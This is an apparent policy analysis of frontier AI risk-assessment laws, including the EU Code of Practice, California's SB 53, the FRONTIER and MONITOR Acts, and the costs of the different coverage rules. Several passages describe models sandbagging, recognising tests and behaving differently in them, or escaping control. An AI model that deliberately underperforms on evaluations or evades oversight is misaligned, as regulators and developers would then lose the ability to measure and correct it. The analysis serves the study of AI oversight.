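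Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A developer that allowed one attempt could honestly report 10%. If the legal limit were 50%, the number of attempts would determine whether the law covered the model. For full assessments, the Code of Practice requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as a realistic attacker could.

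A model may also score low because it can tell that it is being tested and performs worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires testers to use methods that minimise this risk, and it lists a model's ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk. These precautions need skilled staff and access to the model's internal workings, so they don't fit well into a cheap test for deciding who needs a more expensive one.

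A falsely low capability score does more damage when it determines whether the law covers a model than when it is part of a covered model's risk assessment. Outside evaluators or later monitoring may reveal the mistake if the model is covered, but the developer of an exempted model may have no duty to test it further. This is a reason to use capability tests to bring in models below a compute threshold, or to lighten the duties for models above it, rather than as the only test of coverage.

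CAISI would still need a way to test models whose developers had no duty to cooperate. It could download open-weight models and examine them fully. With a closed model, it might have only an ordinary customer's access, and the developer's filters could hide the abilities CAISI was looking for.

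## What developers must do before release

A developer's workload depends on what the law covering its model requires. California mainly requires developers to publish a report. The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks for larger developers, and a Senate bill introduced in December 2026 would make developers wait for approval. Among these measures, the EU's Code of Practice gives the most detail on the assessment itself. In July 2025, CSET called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

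### One model under the EU's Code of Practice

Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell access to it through an API. The model is above both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American threshold for frontier models. The company has signed the Code, which is voluntary. (A provider that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.)

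Some of the work comes before training ends. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to write a safety and security framework, which sets out how they will assess their models and how much risk they will accept, and to run light tests at chosen points during development. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a free template for this framework. A later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), also draws on California's SB 53, so a developer could use it as a starting point for both sets of rules.

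The Code leaves much of the division of work to the company. The middle column below shows one likely arrangement.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Safety staff, with advice from specialists | A list of risks, with scenarios for how each could cause harm |
| Test capabilities | The company's testers and independent evaluators | Test results for each risk |
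| Estimate risk | Safety staff | An estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is |
| Compare with limits | Safety staff and managers | A judgement on whether each risk is acceptable |
| Add safeguards | Engineers and security staff | Safeguards, with evidence of how well they work |
| Decide | Senior managers | A decision to release, restrict or hold back the model |
| Report | Safety staff and lawyers | A Model Report for the AI Office |

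The safety staff start with four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks that this model might create. They write scenarios for each risk, which for cyberattacks might include a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

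Testers then run the model against simulated company networks. Suppose they build 40 networks and the model breaks into 18, while the developer's previous model broke into six. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The staff also gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts.

The company then estimates how likely the hospital attack is and how much damage it would do. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words. Nobody knows how many criminal groups would try such an attack, so the company describes the risk as "moderate likelihood, severe harm", based mainly on the test result.

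Before testing, the company had written into its framework that any model able to break into at least 20 of the 40 networks needs stronger safeguards. This model broke into 18, which is below that limit. But the Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do. The company had chosen a margin of five networks, so any model that breaks into 15 or more, including this one, needs the stronger safeguards.

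The weakness in this step is that the company chose both the limit and the margin. A rival with a limit of 30 and the same margin could release an identical model without the extra safeguards. It would have to justify its limit to the AI Office, but the Code gives no figure to judge that limit against.

The engineers now train the model to refuse requests for help with break-ins and add a filter that blocks suspicious ones. They also improve the weights' protection against theft. Outside testers send 500 disguised requests, and 60 get through. After the engineers improve the filter, five of another 500 do. At that 1% failure rate, an attacker who sent 100 different requests would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100, if each attempt is independent). The company therefore also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them. Its staff then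 estimate the risk again with all the safeguards in place.

Senior managers may release the model only if the company judges the remaining risks acceptable. They could release it to everyone, start with a small group of trusted customers, or hold it back. Their decision covers only access through the API, so publishing the weights later would require a new decision.

Finally, the company gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time of release. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The public may see only a summary. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute.

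### Publishing a report

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

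A small frontier developer in California has to publish a report but not a risk assessment. The report could legally omit whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would require every frontier developer's report to include information on each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, and its results. But the bill requires frameworks only from large developers, so a startup without one could argue that it had no assessments to report. To close this gap, the bill would have to require every frontier developer to do at least a short assessment.

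A developer could redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its security. It would have to explain each redaction and send the full version to the Commerce Department, so officials could check whether it was hiding something embarrassing. The bill would ban knowingly false statements in these reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so publishing a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

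### Audits and independent verification

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of large developers, because a published report may be incomplete or wrong and outsiders usually can't check it against the company's records. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

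The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. In the earlier example, an auditor would check that the company ran the test on 40 networks and added safeguards when the score reached 15. The rival with a limit of 30 could also pass, as long as it kept to that limit.

For very large developers, the bill also requires a review of whether the framework itself is good enough. A licensed independent verification organisation would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. It could conclude that the rival's limit was too high and recommend a lower one.

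The developer would still choose its own checker, and a lenient organisation might attract more customers. The bill tries to counter this by revoking an organisation's licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The organisation must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, which may be hard because many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

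Neither check has to take place before a particular release. A company could release a model a month after its yearly audit, 11 months before the next one. The verification organisation would watch more closely, but the company would not need its approval to release a model.

Verification would also start late. The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the requirement would not apply to very large developers until at least a year after the department licensed the first organisation able to do the work. If Congress passed the July text in January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days, the requirement would begin in July 2028 at the earliest.

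### Permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act, whereas the draft SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators.

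*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give the government the power to block a model and impose a duty of care on AI companies. A blocking power is weaker than a licensing requirement because a developer can release its model unless officials act in time. If officials are slow or short of staff, the public bears the risk, whereas under licensing the developer would have to wait for permission.

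The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they file a yearly statement and pay a fee. The statement gives the company's addresses, main owners and contact details. This requirement resembles a licence but is much lighter, because the bill does not require officials to approve the model.

The table compares what each regime would require from a frontier developer.

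| Regime | Due by release | Continuing checks | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment and a report to the AI Office | Monitoring, updates and incident reports | The developer, though the Commission can later order a recall |
| California's SB 53 | Public report, with risk summaries from large developers | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks from large developers | The developer |
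| FRONTIER Act, July text | Public report | Incident reports; yearly audit if large; review at least every six months if very large | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Independent verification | The government |

### Federal practice in the United States

While Congress debates these bills, federal practice is based on an executive order and an agreement with six companies. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives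 the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian standards body.

The order uses a capability test, with no threshold for compute or revenue. It could therefore cover a small model that is very good at finding software flaws, which a threshold of 10^26 operations might exclude. But a model that could help with a biological weapon and was mediocre at hacking would not meet the cyber test. Because the tests are classified, it is hard for developers to tell in advance whether their models are covered. The framework partly solves this by letting them ask the government about a model still in development.

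A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public launch may come later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted only 14.

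The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already need something like permission to release a model, with no published criteria and no statutory right to a decision by a set date.

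Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as a turn from the June order towards a lighter approach, which Trump described as corporate "self-policing".

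CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and, according to the White House, agreed to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committees by the same date.

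The December deadline applies only to the companies that signed the accord, although Hashim and colleagues describe it as a deadline for frontier developers. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the September meeting without signing. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December who had not yet examined any models. The accord requires the auditor to assess whether the safeguards work as intended, but the reported dates do not include a deadline for finishing that assessment.

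### Why publication can reach more developers than permission

If a coverage rule wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer loses more when the duty is heavier. Under a publication duty, it must write a document, which it could base partly on its ordinary product information. An audit adds an outside auditor's fees and weeks of staff time. Under a permission requirement, the developer must also delay its release and may receive a refusal it can't afford to challenge.

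Officials must also spend time on every model that needs permission. Suppose a regulator has ten teams and each takes four weeks to review a model, so they can review 130 models a year. If the law covers 60 releases a year, the teams can keep up and spend longer on the difficult ones. If it covers 500, they would end the first year with a backlog of 370 models, which would take almost three more years to clear even if no new ones arrived.

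Lawmakers could set a deadline to prevent a queue of models awaiting evaluation, but this would weaken the check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. The Institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If such a rule covered hundreds of harmless models, CAISI would have less time for the few dangerous ones, and some of those might be released untested.

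Under a publication requirement, a developer can release its model without waiting for anyone to read its report. Officials and researchers can then choose which reports deserve attention. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach for smaller frontier developers. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the act a "visibility bill" at heart, though one with strong emergency powers.

A report protects people only if it contains useful facts and somebody acts on them. Thousands of reports listing languages and release dates would add little to safety. A broad duty to publish would do more if developers also had to report whether they tested for dangerous abilities and what they found. Even then, a careless developer could publish an honest report and release a dangerous model the same day. This is a good reason to require permission before release for models that could contribute to mass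 deaths, provided the law can identify those models without including hundreds of others.

### What an assessment can miss

Even a careful assessment examines only a small sample of what people will do with a model. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.9999^1000). If the public then has 10 million similar conversations a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times daily. Testers are more likely to find such faults if they concentrate on risky subjects, but they have to know which subjects those are.

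Users also find abilities that testers missed, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. For instance, a customer might connect a model to new software that makes it much better at hacking. This can happen without any change to the model's parameters, so an assessment that was correct at release could be wrong six months later.

Some failures may be getting harder to find. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. The institute campaigns for mandatory audits, so it has a stake in the argument, but models that recognise tests and behave differently in them are also harder to oversee.

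These limits are the reason to monitor models after release. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must keep collecting evidence about its model from sources such as user reports, outside researchers and records of misuse, and update its Model Report when its earlier reasoning no longer holds. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. If someone steals a model's weights, the Code allows five days for a first report, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours.

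Incident reports are most useful when they include near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally count something as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, while the federal draft of June 2026 did not require harm. The July text likewise counts any loss of control of a frontier model. Developers would then have to report a model's escape even if it did no harm, and others could fix the same weakness before it hurt anyone. But lawmakers may struggle to define such events. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the Institute for Security and Technology found that the US still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

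Monitoring for misuse may require a developer to examine private conversations, and a customer such as a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to object. Monitoring also does little for open-weight models, because the developer can't see how people use their copies. For these models, developers have to use the assessment before release to find most of what monitoring would otherwise catch later.

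## What the assessments cost and when wider coverage is worth it

The $1 million price for a full assessment is invented, but it is close to a fairly detailed estimate for the EU. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the extra cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules at about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The Future Society is a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, and the analysis names no outside funder. The analysis used Parliament's draft because it was the strictest text under negotiation in December 2023, so the figures don't correspond exactly to any duty in the final Act.

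### The cost per model

| Item | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

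The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation would take five extra staff three months. Two would be researchers on €424,906 a year each, the highest salary it found in Anthropic's job advertisements for such work, and three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000 each. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

Outside experts cost $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat fee of €30,000 based on the cost of certifying products such as cars and medical devices. The developer also paid its own staff to help the experts. One in ten models trained with 10^24 operations would fail and need a second evaluation, compared with nine in ten at 10^26. The documentation figure came from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated costs for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

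Most of these assumptions raise the total, but the percentages in the last row are too low because The Future Society compared compliance costs with the price of buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. On that basis, a model trained with 10^26 operations needs an investment of about €2 billion. The computing for one such training run cost roughly $100 million at 2023 prices, and €1.4 million is about 1.5% of that, which is still a small share.

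The estimate also leaves out the testing that leading companies already did voluntarily. A developer with no safety team would have to pay for this testing and for fixing any problems found. But a developer with several models could probably reuse much of its quality management system.

### Official estimates of staff time

US officials have estimated how much time a narrower duty would take. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies with the largest models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected at most 15 companies to report, spending 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours a year per company.

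Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told BIS that the figure was much too low. The head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $148 an hour, a consultants' rate Rinehart quotes, that would pay for 3,850 to 5,510 hours, more than ten times the official figure.

Neither side published much evidence. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, which found that agencies often base such estimates on their staff's personal judgement. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

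Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their first-year estimates for the BIS rule were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. His later article, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), reports chatbot estimates for the RAISE Act of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the consultants' rate, the first year would cost $158,000 to $416,000.

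These answers are weak evidence, because the chatbots had no records of what complying with either rule had taken. The RAISE Act figures are also for the text before New York amended it. In her memorandum on signing the act, Governor Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

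Other official figures cover different costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that bringing a high-risk AI system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state budget, including enforcement of whistleblower protections.

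### What tests and evaluators cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of running standard tests. One academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agent tests, or some $4,400 per model. Running every test eight times would raise the total to about $320,000, or $35,600 per model. Repetition matters because agents' results vary from run to run. On one customer-service test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

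Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a test of general assistant tasks, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A regulator therefore can't judge an assessment's quality by how much the developer spent on it.

Tests for dangerous abilities can require expensive materials as well as computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws could cost $1 million to $2 million before any model took it, although several developers could share the expense.

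Annual costs per company at the frontier may be much higher than The Future Society's estimate for one model. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into a fund for outside assessments. The proposal compares this amount to an average audit fee, but it is a funding target, not a measurement of what the assessments cost.

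METR is one of the best-known evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models and free use of them. Its examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which shows how long such work can take but not what a commercial firm would charge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot as having "no established template", so later assessments may need less time.

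### Small developers and open-weight projects

A small developer would struggle to pay for a full assessment. If a company spent €500,000 training a model and had to buy everything in the first column of The Future Society's estimate, it would pay more for compliance than it had for training. The Future Society made no estimate for models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, and it assumed the law would put lighter duties on smaller models.

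A first screen is far cheaper. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the cost, at April 2025 prices, of running three tests that cover graduate-level science, hacking exercises and difficult assistant tasks.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Hacking exercises | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
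| Assistant tasks | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |
| Total | $1,543.43 | $12.03 | $17.94 |

The two cheaper models are open-weight, and nearly all the cost of screening them would be the time of the person who runs the tests and writes up the results. California's estimate for a different kind of assessment gives some idea of how long that might take. Economists working for the state expected a business to spend 120 hours on a privacy risk assessment in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. A short screen of a small model might therefore cost less than $10,000.

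Screening can also use fewer questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing needed for one set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the largest reduction was only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task involves a long series of steps. A screen that uses little computing is therefore less suited to finding a model that can carry out a long cyberattack.

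The $6,768 assessment is cheap for one business, but if all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law had to do it, they would spend $354 million in the first year. Rinehart puts the official estimate, which assumes fewer businesses are affected, at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the state's figures, $207 million in the first year and up to $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $800 million over the same period, so Rinehart's total seems to be about ten times too high.

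One advantage for open-weight developers is that others can test their models for them. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, but only after release.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, opposed the RAISE Act when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. It argued that the act would limit access to American models and discourage research and collaboration. This is a prediction, not a cost estimate, but it points to a loss that counts of staff hours leave out. If a volunteer decides not to publish a model because of the requirements, no hours go to compliance, but people who would have used the model have to do without it.

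The cost to startups depends largely on who pays for the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, warned that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to build its first frontier model. The proposal left open who would pay. If the government paid the evaluators, the startup would still lose staff time and perhaps some weeks, but it wouldn't need $1 million in cash.

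### The $600 billion figure

A much larger number often comes up in the American debate. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. Its author, Trevor Wagener, is chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

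The smaller part of the total, $39 billion, is cheaper government purchasing. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and similar contractors over ten years. CCIA's research found that AI tools make workers 15% more productive, and Wagener assumes that a single national rulebook would increase the use of these tools by 20%:

0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

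The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and multiplies each year's added GDP by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects in tax.

This calculation treats all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI as a result of the override, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. If state laws prevented a tenth of that growth, the extra tax would be about $56 billion. In another version of the analysis, Wagener estimates at most $269 billion for the same policy. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the $600 billion figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

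No part of the $600 billion is an estimate of what risk assessments cost. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using data last updated that July. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier model laws later, so the count excludes them. Overriding state laws wouldn't necessarily end assessments, because the FRONTIER Act would require them under federal law.

### What delay costs

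Delay can cost a developer far more than the assessment itself, and two events in 2026 give some idea of how. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

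Both events show what can happen when a government controls whether a model is on sale, but neither resulted from an assessment law, so they don't show what an assessment costs. The Anthropic case was also harsher than an ordinary delay because customers lost models they were already using, whereas a rule that postpones a new model leaves the old one available.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day and its release is 19 days late, as long as Anthropic's two models were unavailable. The developer misses $95 million in sales. If customers make up half of that later, it loses $47.5 million, compared with $1 million for the assessment. (These figures are invented.)

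An assessment does not have to cause such a delay if testers can work while the developer is still refining the model. In practice, companies tend to save time by shortening the tests. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. A legal minimum of, say, three weeks would improve their work, but in this example each week it delayed a release would postpone $35 million of sales.

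### When an assessment is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these costs with the danger. A model is worth assessing when

p × h > c

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, h is the harm an assessment would avert if the model is dangerous, and c is the cost of the assessment, including the cost of any delay.

The value of h is much smaller than the damage in the worst case. Suppose that a dangerous model could contribute to a $10 billion disaster. There is a 2% chance that somebody would actually use it that way, and a 50% chance that an assessment would lead the developer to prevent it:

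$10 billion × 0.02 × 0.5 = $100 million

If h is $100 million, a $1 million assessment is worthwhile when p is above 1%. A $10,000 screen is worthwhile when p is above 0.01%, so a lighter duty can sensibly cover many more models. But if the $1 million assessment also causes a delay that costs $47.5 million, p has to be above 48.5%.

Under the same rule, some models aren't worth assessing. If the student's hobby model has a one in ten million chance of being dangerous, p × h is $10, which is less than an hour of an assessor's time costs.

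### Four coverage rules compared

A legislature can't estimate p for every model, so it has to choose a coverage rule for all of them. As an invented example, suppose developers plan to release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a full assessment costs $1 million and always identifies a dangerous model.

An intent-to-deploy rule requires 1,000 full assessments. A compute threshold covers 35 models, seven of them dangerous. If the threshold rule also exempts small developers, it covers 25 models, six of them dangerous.

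The fourth rule is a two-stage filter. Developers first screen every model, at $10,000 each. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous models, or nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 10% of the 990 harmless ones, or 99. Developers spend $10 million on screening and $108 million on full assessments of the 108 flagged models.

| Coverage rule | Full assessments | Dangerous models caught | Total cost | Cost of each extra dangerous model caught |
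|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold and size limit | 25 | 6 | $25 million | $4.2 million, compared with no rule |
| Compute threshold | 35 | 7 | $35 million | $10 million |
| Screen of every model | 108 | 9 | $118 million | $41.5 million |
| Intent to deploy | 1,000 | 10 | $1,000 million | $882 million |

The last column shows each rule's extra cost per extra dangerous model caught, compared with the rule in the row above. Moving from the compute threshold to screening, for example, costs another $83 million and catches two more models.

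An intent-to-deploy rule catches ten dangerous models for $1 billion, an average of $100 million each. But nine of them could have been caught for $118 million in total, so catching the tenth costs an additional $882 million.

The best rule depends on h. The next table shows h times the number of dangerous models caught, minus the total cost, in millions of dollars.

| Coverage rule | h = $20 million | h = $100 million | h = $1 billion |
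|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold and size limit | 95 | 575 | 5,975 |
| Compute threshold | 105 | 665 | 6,965 |
| Screen of every model | 62 | 782 | 8,882 |
| Intent to deploy | −800 | 0 | 9,000 |

If h is $20 million, the compute threshold is best. At $100 million, screening every model is best, and an intent-to-deploy rule costs exactly as much as it saves. At $1 billion, the intent-to-deploy rule is best by a narrow margin.

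Lawmakers could also combine two of the rules by requiring a full assessment for all 35 models above the compute threshold and the cheap screen for the other 965. On average, the screen would flag 2.7 of the three dangerous models below the threshold and 96.2 harmless ones. The combined rule would catch 9.7 dangerous models at a total cost of about $144 million. With h at $100 million, its net benefit is $826 million, higher than that of any of the four rules. With h at $1 billion, its net benefit is $9,556 million, compared with $9,000 million for the intent-to-deploy rule. Assessing every model would catch the remaining 0.3 of a dangerous model but cost about $856 million more, or nearly $2.9 billion per additional dangerous model caught.

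### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows how many models in 1,000 are dangerous. If the number is one rather than ten, and each rule catches the same proportion as before, the benefit falls by 90% but the cost hardly falls. Moving from the compute threshold to screening would then cost about $379 million for each additional dangerous model caught. With h at $100 million, the compute threshold would be the better choice.

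The result also depends on whether developers evade the screen or models sandbag on it. If the screen detected only 60% of dangerous models, it would catch six of the ten at a cost of $115 million, fewer than the compute threshold catches for $35 million. Combining the two rules limits this loss, because models above the threshold get a full assessment whatever their score on the screen.

Full assessments can also miss dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so some faults appeared only in use. If a full assessment identified 70% of dangerous models, every rule would catch 30% fewer of them, and the cost per model caught would rise by about 43%.

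The supply of qualified evaluators also limits how many models can be assessed. If evaluators could do only 50 full assessments a year, they could cover the 35 models above the compute threshold but not the 108 that the screen flags. Requiring all 108 assessments would raise their price or lower their quality. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats this as a reason for narrow coverage.

A shortage of assessors could also keep new companies out. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, gives the hypothetical example of a bridge-building industry where only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's auditors would examine the market for assessors every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry. This would reveal a shortage, but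 more assessors would still have to be trained.

The hardest problem is putting a value on h. According to The News International, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the threat was imminent and exceeded 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These are alternative thresholds, so they don't imply that 50 deaths are worth $1 billion. The calculation is hardly usable for the very worst disasters. If an assessment would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million, h is $1 million, and even the narrowest rule in the example loses money. If the reduction is one in a thousand, h is $1 billion, and wide coverage is justified. Legislatures currently have no test or historical record that shows which estimate is closer.

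### What each side disputes

The cost of the assessment itself hardly affects the result for the largest developers, though much of the public argument is about c. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and h is $1 billion, p × h is $100 million, which is more than the largest proposed contribution to an assessment fund, $50 million. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls the cost "trivial for trillion dollar companies" and says critics don't bother to estimate it. Rinehart did estimate it, and his highest figure for the RAISE Act comes to less than $0.5 million in the first year at the consultants' rate.

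OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, the first in the US to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq. It also supports a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. These endorsements are good evidence that OpenAI can afford audits, but they don't show whether a startup could.

Industry groups have a stronger case on costs that are harder to measure, such as delay, conflicting state rules and abandoned projects. These costs also grow the most when a law covers small developers or makes them wait for permission.

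The disagreement about p mainly concerns models near or below the compute threshold. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, in effect argues that p is very low for many of the models that a compute threshold will soon cover. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that tests based on computing costs could mislabel harmless systems and overlook smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The concern about smaller models is an argument for wider coverage, at least by a cheap screen.

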